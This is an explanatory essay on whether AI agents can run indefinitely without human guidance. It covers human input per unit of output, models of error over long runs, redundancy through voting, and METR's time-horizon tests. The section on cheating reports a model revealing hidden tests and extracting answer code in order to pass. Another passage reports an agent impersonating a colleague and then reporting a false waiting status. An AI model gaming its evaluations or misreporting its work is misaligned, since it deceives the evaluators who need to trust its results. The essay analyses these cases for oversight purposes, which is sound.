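# Can AI agents run indefinitely without human guidance, and how much human input do they need?

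## What it means to run without human guidance

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives a goal, chooses an action such as running code or sending an email, gets the result back as text, and chooses again. A person usually watched early agents, ready to type the next request. By the spring of 2026, engineers were leaving agents to work for hours, days or even weeks. *Long-running Agents*, by the software engineer Osmani (2026), gives examples from Anthropic, Google and the programming-tool company Cursor. That raises the question of whether agents could run indefinitely without human guidance and, if not, how much human input they need for what they produce.

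In the literal sense, AI agents can run indefinitely without human guidance. A programmer can put any agent in an endless loop with a few lines of code, and it will run until the money or electricity runs out. The best-known version is the Ralph loop, created by the programmer Geoffrey Huntley. A short script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from that task and some saved notes, calls the agent, runs tests on the result, records what happened, updates the list and starts again. Agents can also refill the list. Osmani mentions a variant in which one loop reads daily reports, another turns them into plans and another writes the code. But running continuously doesn't make an agent's output useful. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes a loop that was given bad specifications and produced poor work.

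In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, with a prompt that told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The text that an agent wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next, and it could keep notes in a small database. The agents stayed busy in all 18 runs. In seven they set up projects, in four they ran small experiments on their own behaviour, and in seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. One run with OpenAI's o3 model produced a new variant of an algorithm modelled on ant colonies, some equations for it, and a simulation in Python. The agent couldn't run the simulation, so it read the code over and listed four bugs, but nothing in the set-up could show whether the algorithm worked. Szeider stopped every run after ten cycles, so the experiment doesn't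 show what the agents would do over much longer runs.

It is easy to make an agent that never stops, but it is unclear whether the agent will keep producing work that someone wants, and how much of people's time that would take.

### The context window and the harness

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each action an agent takes and each result it gets adds text, so a long run fills even a window of a million tokens. Performance gets worse well before the window is full, according to Osmani, and a fresh session starts with none of the earlier text.

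The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, carries out the actions, stores notes, starts further agents and restarts failed ones. When a context window fills up, the harness can open a new one and load a summary of the work so far. A run, meaning one continuous stretch of work towards a goal, can therefore span hundreds of windows and several models.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, complain that researchers confuse three things: the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to, and whether the whole system keeps information between sessions. A harness can get a model with a small context window through a task of thousands of steps by summarising heavily, though this may lose important details. A model with a very large window may still keep nothing between sessions. The survey also reports that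 the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a claim about how long a model can work is usually a claim about the model and its harness together.

### Three ways to measure a long run

When a company announces that its agent worked for thirty hours, it is reporting running time, which is how long the machine was busy. Anthropic measures this for its programming agent, Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Running time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because slower hardware lengthens it and splitting the job among ten agents shortens it, even when the same work gets done.

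Researchers who test agents mostly use another measure, the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A published time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that an agent completes with a stated probability.

Neither figure measures how long a run keeps adding something useful. An agent may do good work for six hours and spend the next sixty undoing it. Osmani (2026) suggests in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that teams record their longest unattended run that ended in accepted work, which comes close to this third measure.

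Running time, equivalent human effort and the useful stretch of a run can differ greatly. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 build a Boltzmann solver, a program that cosmologists use to calculate how matter and radiation evolved in the early universe. The agent ran for a few days, and the result agreed with CLASS, an established program of the same kind, to within one per cent. Osmani puts the equivalent human effort at months to years. The useful stretch ended roughly when the solver matched CLASS, since an agent left looping on a finished program adds little but running time.

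A model can also keep running while doing almost no useful work. In the online discussion *I think Yann Lecun was right about LLMs*, from early 2025, a commenter describes asking Grok 3 for a playing card whose name contains each vowel once, in alphabetical order. The model ran for ten minutes, tested the same wrong card about 800 times and then timed out.

### What people supply

Suppose a veterinary clinic has an agent build a web page where pet owners can book appointments. The people at the clinic supply at least nine kinds of input.

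| Kind of input | In the clinic's project |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | The owner wants fewer phone calls at the front desk. |
| Specification | Appointments last half an hour, surgery takes up Friday mornings, and a reminder goes out the day before. |
| Missing facts | Only one of the two vets treats reptiles, and nobody has ever written that down. |
| Correction | The agent starts building accounts with passwords, and the receptionist tells it to use phone numbers. |
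| Approval | The owner agrees to the first text message to all 2,000 clients. |
| Judgment of quality | The page passes every test, but the receptionist sees that older clients miss the "confirm" button. |
| Money | The clinic pays for the model, the hosting and the text messages. |
| Accounts | The owner signs up for a web address and a messaging service in the clinic's legal name. |
| Machines | The clinic rents a server. |

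Guidance is anything that tells the agent what to do or whether it did it well, from the goal down to the judgment of quality. Money, accounts and machines keep the agent running but don't direct it, so an agent could in principle need no guidance and still depend completely on someone to pay for it.

People can give an agent guidance before a run starts. Osmani advises settling the goal, scope, permissions, stopping condition, evidence of success, budget and whom to contact if something goes wrong. In the earlier essay, Osmani says that defining work clearly enough for an agent to run on it for a day is harder than doing the work yourself. This is one engineer's impression, but if it is roughly right, a run with no human messages may still have taken someone days to prepare.

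The same caution applies to agents that pick their own tasks. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a session that began automatically once the user had been away for 30 minutes. Without any instruction, the agent chose its own jobs from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. But people had already provided guidance by writing those routines and a policy that allowed reports, new tools and reversible maintenance but prohibited payments, publication and destructive changes.

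How often an agent interrupts people also depends partly on its settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule that the agent should pause for a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under that rule, the clinic's mass text message needs approval however high the estimated chance of success, because nobody can unsend it. If the clinic lowers the threshold and raises the spending limit, it will immediately get fewer interruptions, even though the agent has not improved.

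### Human input per output

In *Please Stop Talking About AGI*, Morris (2025) proposed measuring the ratio of human input to useful AI output instead of guessing when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The idea came from self-driving cars. After several companies missed their deadlines for full autonomy, engineers began counting the miles a car drives per human intervention. One report at the time gave a figure of thirteen miles for Teslas, which Morris thought was a little low. This number can improve for years without anyone having to decide whether the car "really" drives itself.

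For agents the ratio is

h = H / Y

where H is the human time that goes into a run and Y is the amount of useful work that comes out. If the clinic's staff spend 12 hours on the project and accept 40 features, h is 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, per feature. H includes the time spent writing the specification beforehand and checking the result afterwards. It is better to count hours than interventions, because, as another commenter in *I think Yann Lecun was right about LLMs* points out, the effort behind each one varies widely. A nod of approval and a rewritten specification would each count as one.

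Y is harder to measure. Counting accepted features is enough for one clinic, but comparing a booking page with a Boltzmann solver requires a common unit, such as the hours a skilled person would have needed. Rejected work doesn't count, and a feature that breaks a month later should be subtracted from the total. If a thousand runs share one test suite, a thousandth of the time spent writing it should count toward each run.

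There are three possibilities for h in the long run. It may reach zero, so that agents eventually produce useful work with no human time. It may shrink toward zero forever without reaching it. Or it may stop at a floor above zero that no improvement in models or harnesses can lower.

The last two are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose a feature takes one hour of human time today. If that time halves every year, the feature will take 30 minutes after one year, 7.5 minutes after three and 3.5 seconds after ten. If instead 6 of the 60 minutes can never be removed and only the other 54 halve each year, it will take 33 minutes after one year, just under 13 after three and about 6 after ten, and it will never fall below 6. No realistic measurement would separate 30 minutes from 33. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence against a floor, and the case against one has to rest largely on what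 people spend the remaining minutes doing.

A very small h also doesn't show that h is close to reaching zero. Farm machinery has greatly reduced the labour needed to produce a tonne of grain, but if every farm worker stayed at home, there would be no harvest. Finding out whether agents can do without people requires removing the people and seeing what happens to Y.

As of late 2026, even companies with strong reasons to reduce human input still report some. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its own AI research and development, in which Claude leads 26% of the work, at least collaborates on more than 90%, and operates fully autonomously in no part that the company measured. The same paper warns that such totals can hide individual lines of research in which AI leads every task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which defines autonomy as the ability to operate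 without human intervention or guidance, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it cites a 2025 source for this claim.

### Why total human hours can rise

Total human time can rise even as h falls, because it equals h multiplied by Y, and Y may grow faster than h shrinks. For example, a firm's staff might spend 1,000 hours a year guiding agents that finish 100 projects, so h is 10 hours. If output later grows 100-fold to 10,000 projects while human time triples to 3,000 hours, h falls by 97% to 0.3 hours.

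The essay *After Automation* describes something like this at a company of almost 30 people, where nobody writes code by hand anymore and AI answers most of the author's email. Yet there seems to be more human work than ever. This is an impression without a count of hours, so it illustrates the arithmetic more than it tests it.

Ecologists call the largest population that an environment can sustain its carrying capacity. Morris borrowed the term for human input, asking whether the curve of input per output is approaching "some unknowable carrying capacity" or will decay to zero. Here the term means the floor, the level at which the ratio settles. The ecological sense suggests a slightly different meaning, which is more convenient if human time is what runs short. In this sense, carrying capacity is the amount of useful agent work that a fixed supply of human input can sustain.

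Dividing the hours a team has for guiding agents by h, the hours of guidance each feature needs, gives the number of features it can sustain. A team with 40 hours a week can sustain about 133 features a week when each takes 0.3 hours. If h can't fall below 0.1 hours, the same team can never sustain more than 400 a week, however many agents it buys. If h can keep falling towards zero, there is no such limit. The number of agents one person can look after at once also depends on how often each agent needs help. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, the Swedish research institute RISE already sees the bottleneck moving from production to people's capacity to understand what is going on well enough to steer it.

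The answer also matters for safety. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of the goals that AI systems pursue. More autonomy comes with less human control. As long as agents need guidance, people have a crude brake, because useful work stops if nobody answers questions or approves results. Stopping a system with an h of zero would instead mean cutting off its money, accounts or machines. Morris calls economic output with no human input a "frightening" outcome. A tiny h that never reaches zero is somewhat worrying too, because a handful of people could keep an enormous amount of agent work going even if everyone else refused to help.

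## Mathematical models of error in long runs

Whether an agent can work indefinitely depends more on whether its mistakes get repaired than on how often it makes them. The simplest mathematical models ignore repair and treat any serious mistake as the end of the run. They are still the best place to start because researchers have fitted them to real test results.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared agents to radioactive atoms. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is exactly as likely to decay in the next minute as a new one. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a run which has gone well so far fails next, is constant in the same way. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then

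S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the half-life, the length of task that the agent finishes half the time. Both t and T are in hours of skilled human work, not running time.

A T of 40 hours, about one working week, is realistic for late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models reached roughly this level in the latest tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent with this T finishes 50% of 40-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the agent finishes 25% of 80-hour tasks. A 400-hour task is ten half-lives long, so the agent finishes only about 0.1% of those. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 13 hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

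Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. His evidence was METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finished half of the tasks that take people 59 minutes and 80% of those that take 15 minutes. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.25, while a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32. Ord thought this was close enough given the noise, but had not formally tested whether another curve would fit better.

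### A falling hazard rate

The people METR tested did better on long tasks than a half-life model predicts. They finished about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts they would finish about 6% of the 12-hour ones, but they finished more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at going back and fixing earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with the Weibull curve, which engineers use for machine parts that wear out or bed in. It adds one number, k:

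S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With T at 40 hours and k at 0.7, the hazard rate is about 3.7% per hour after one hour, 1.2% after 40 hours and 0.6% after 400. With the same T, the half-life model gives a constant 1.7%.

| k, with T = 40 hours | Longest task at 99% success | Longest task at 80% success | Success on a 400-hour task |
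| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.37 | 1.5 seconds | 1.9 hours | 20% |
| 0.7 | 6 minutes | 8 hours | 3% |
| 1 | 35 minutes | 13 hours | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 1.5 hours | 17 hours | 0.0001% |

All four curves pass through 50% at 40 hours, so a lower k means a higher success rate on longer tasks and a lower one on shorter tasks. At 400 hours, the expected success rate is about 1 in 30 with k at 0.7 and about 1 in 1,000 with k at 1. The figure of 1.5 seconds shows why the ends of these curves shouldn't be taken literally.

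Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their values of k cluster around 0.6.

Newer models don't seem to have a different k from older ones. Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Larger models had a lower hazard rate throughout, but it fell no faster. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, because its results were very good at the 50% success mark but only average at 80%, and he was "pretty puzzled" when its k was similar to other models'. METR (2026) compared about a dozen ways of fitting the success curve and best predicted results on unseen tasks by giving all models the same slope. That is weak evidence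 against a change in shape, since estimating a separate slope for each model mostly added noise.

The samples are small. METR's suite had about 230 tasks at that point, and none would take a person more than 30 hours, so every figure for a 400-hour task comes from extending the curve to more than ten times the length of the longest task. METR normally uses a log-logistic curve instead of a Weibull. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted better for seven models, but Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. METR (2026) estimates that researchers would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths to measure 99% horizons properly.

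Even T is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, an estimated half-life of 40 hours could actually be 17 or 92 hours.

### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

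More data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the hazard rate falls during a run. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 160 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours, and the hazard rate is constant within each task. The agent would finish 73% of the 10-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would then finish 28% of the 40-hour ones, but it finishes 45% because it still completes most of the easy ones. The combined results would therefore show a falling hazard rate even though the rate is constant in every run.

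Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with k below 1 can come from tasks whose hazard rates are constant or even rising. The fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within a task. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it has survived the first few hours.

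Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others of the same length, differences between tasks must account for much of the curve. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no sign of a falling hazard rate within tasks. For several leading models, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, it seemed to rise for nine out of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, so I wouldn't put much weight on the rise.

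There is also direct evidence that a step can get harder merely because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when its chain went from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although on Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports as its main finding that success fell geometrically with the number of steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it also reports a hazard rate that accelerates within a run.

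Zhao's chains involve no tools and last only minutes, so they may tell us little about a week of programming. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks adds much less difficulty for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On balance, success across tasks falls more slowly than a half-life model predicts, but nobody has shown that the hazard rate falls within a run.

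### Errors that the agent repairs

Agents often make mistakes that don't end the run. When a test fails, for example, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and carries on. If it notices and repairs every error, it alternates between working and repairing, and can continue indefinitely without help, however many errors it makes. If it makes one error per hour of work and each repair takes 15 minutes, it does four hours of work in every five hours of running time.

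Repairs can cause errors too. If half of all repairs introduce a new error, the agent has about twice as many errors to fix, which is tolerable. If each repair causes one or more new errors on average, the agent may never get back to its original task.

Now suppose that a share q of errors goes undetected. An undetected error here is one that the system cannot notice and undo without outside help, so it includes an error that the agent spots but can't fix. If errors arise at rate r, undetected ones arise at rate rq, and the average time between them is

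1 / (rq)

If an agent makes one error per hour (r) and fails to repair 1% of its errors (q), it needs outside help about every 100 hours. In 1,000 hours it makes about 1,000 errors and repairs about 990, leaving about ten for people to fix. If each fix takes half an hour, people spend about five hours in total.

In this model, the minimum amount of human help depends on the number of undetected errors, not the total number of errors. An agent that makes ten errors an hour and misses one in a thousand needs help as often as one that makes one error an hour and misses one in a hundred. A better checker can therefore reduce the need for help even if the agent makes just as many errors. An agent that makes half as many errors still needs help just as often if the remaining ones are twice as likely to go undetected. METR also warns that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably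 fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

Tests record only whether the finished task passed, so a half-life measured in them already excludes most errors that the agent repaired. If the hazard rate is constant, a half-life of 40 hours means one fatal error per 58 hours of work on average, however many other errors the agent fixed.

An agent that hasn't detected its error can't tell that it should ask for help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

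People therefore have to check the agent's work even when nothing seems wrong. If someone checks the 100-hour agent every 24 hours, nearly four out of five checks will find no new undetected error. At half an hour per check, 1,000 hours of running require about 21 hours of checking, four times as long as the repairs. Checking less often saves human time, but the agent then builds more work on top of each mistake.

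Agents sometimes miss errors even when the record of the run contains evidence of them. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The fault typically arose about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed it. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the runs. More often the fault was in the plan or policy, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

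These figures suggest that q could fall a lot if agents used the evidence available to them. But q can't be calculated from these figures, because a collection of failed runs leaves out all the runs in which agents recovered from their errors.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers have long built dependable systems from undependable parts. In lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to do this when every component sometimes fails. The published version, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1956), proposed redundancy.

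If three parts each independently give a wrong answer 1% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But the part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a bundle of lines and repeatedly took majority votes across the bundle, so that no single part could spoil the result. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) write in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* that with enough redundancy, "we can drive the probability of error to zero."

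The parts have to be fairly reliable to begin with. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than real brains could be expected to have. Gács (1986) points out that information stored during such a computation also decays unless the machine actively maintains it. An agent that relies on its own saved notes for weeks has a similar problem.

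### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied redundancy to language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed with more. The paper used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

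Each call to the model handled a single move, instead of one agent producing the whole solution. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. No call had to read the history of the run. Zhao's experiment gives a reason to expect this to help. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain.

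For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This k is a number of votes and is unrelated to the Weibull k. Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues saw. Without voting, it would make roughly a thousand errors over the full puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead on each move gives about a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a three-vote lead gives 99.9%.

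The system made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. The formula implies a little over three million usable answers, about three per move. For a task of s steps, the cost grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than s itself, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of s. A task a thousand times longer would cost about 1,500 times as much. This result depends on splitting the work finely. At the same error rate, giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by about 22,000, since two long answers would almost never match exactly.

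A million correct steps is far more than the half-life model predicts for an agent without error correction, but the puzzle is unusually well suited to the method.

Meyerson and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the steps in advance. They put a working strategy in every prompt and defined a step as one move. A short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle, but the point was to test whether language models can carry out instructions reliably. In most projects, someone has to discover the steps along the way. The same researchers also tried letting agents vote on how to divide a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication still has a definite answer.

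Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Correct moves in the puzzle are identical, but two good designs for a clinic's booking page will differ in hundreds of ways, so someone must decide which differences matter before the votes can be counted. A second model could compare the designs, but its mistakes would also affect the result.

### Why copies share their errors

The calculation above also assumes that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. But over the full puzzle, a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

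Copies of one model have the same weights and usually receive the same prompt. Their answers differ only because the software picks some words at random, so they will tend to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If nobody has written down that only one vet at a clinic treats reptiles, a hundred copies will all lack that fact, and they may all let a tortoise's owner book the wrong vet.

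Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its accuracy to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. Even if only one step in 100,000 has this problem, a million-step task contains about ten such steps, and more votes will not fix them.

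METR's data suggest that repeated attempts often fail together. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task, all the attempts passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. This may be partly because some tasks are easier or harder than their length suggests. Whatever the cause, retrying is likely to fix fewer failures than it would if attempts were independent.

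Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using a mixture of models to make errors less alike. Different models may still share training data, and they will all be given the same specification, even if it is wrong. Systems that assign planning, working and judging to separate agents are also prone to shared errors if all the agents run on one model. A test suite or proof checker fails in different ways from a language model, so it can catch errors that every copy makes, as long as the test or the statement to be proved is right.

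### Finding the real values

In the repair model, voting removes the independent errors from q but leaves the shared ones. An engineer who wants a run to need less guidance should therefore measure how often errors escape every check, how many of those errors are common to all the checkers, and how much human time it takes to find and fix each one. These measurements matter much more than the total number of mistakes. Even a run with no undetected errors would need new input if people changed what they wanted.

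None of these models gives error rates for real work, and the values of one error per hour and 1% undetected are only illustrations. q is especially hard to measure because undetected errors don't appear in the agent's records. It could be estimated by planting known errors in a run and counting how many the system finds, as software testers sometimes do, but the count wouldn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

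## How long a task agents can finish alone in controlled tests

Error rates are hard to observe in real work, so researchers test agents on tasks that have a definite end and a known difficulty. The best-known tests are METR's, which are the source of the half-lives in the mathematical models above.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has complete instructions and a way to score the result automatically. The easiest take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one that takes about eight hours, in which the person has to speed up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

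METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

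Next, an agent makes six separate attempts at each task without help, until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

P(t) is the agent's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time t. T is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. b was about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent with the same b and a T of 40 hours would finish 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 33% of 80-hour tasks.

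These percentages are averages over tasks that can vary greatly in difficulty for the agent. METR initially estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their running time is usually much shorter than the horizon. METR also counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but debugging a complex system can be one long task if each fix reveals a new problem.

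### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the collection "nearly saturated", meaning it had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do.

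The estimates became less certain as the models improved. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and the others from the January revision.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
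| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR can set an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, but Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The choice of tasks affected weaker models too. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the January revision, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

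Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee points out that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. In the January collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

The next update to METR's results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection. Models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about a working week, according to Faisal, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had calculated that models would reach a week some time in 2027 if the horizon kept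 doubling every six or seven months.

The working-week figure is very rough because the human times behind it are mostly estimates. The doubling time is probably more reliable. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because timing only the people who finished a task makes it look shorter than it is. But if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

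The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The January revision had already put it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so the November figure confirms fast growth but doesn't show a new acceleration. All these figures are for test tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter in the internal records of OpenAI and Google.

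### Cheating on automatic scores

An agent can sometimes pass an automatically scored task without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

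METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. The agents work alone during the test, but people wrote the instructions, built the scoring programs and checked for cheating. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. A time horizon includes none of this human time, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself mean less human input per output. If a company left an agent running without such reviewers, cheating that they would have caught would become an undetected error.

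### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks that no program could grade. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff rated the designs. A year earlier, every model had scored "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, but the staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use.

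In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they did worse than people but does not give the size of the gap. The arguments probably came from a collection of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Results on this task are also harder to interpret, because people who disagree about an argument may both have good reasons, whereas METR's staff know fairly well whether they would use an evaluation.

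An earlier test found a similar contrast within one model. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

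Models can also fall short on everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

People guide agents partly by deciding what to aim for and whether the result is good enough. METR's results suggest that agents still need help with both, at least in research. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it's hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. A model that goes from clearly failing to barely passing in a year may be useful a year later, so these results don't show that agents will always need this help.

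### Where errors enter a run

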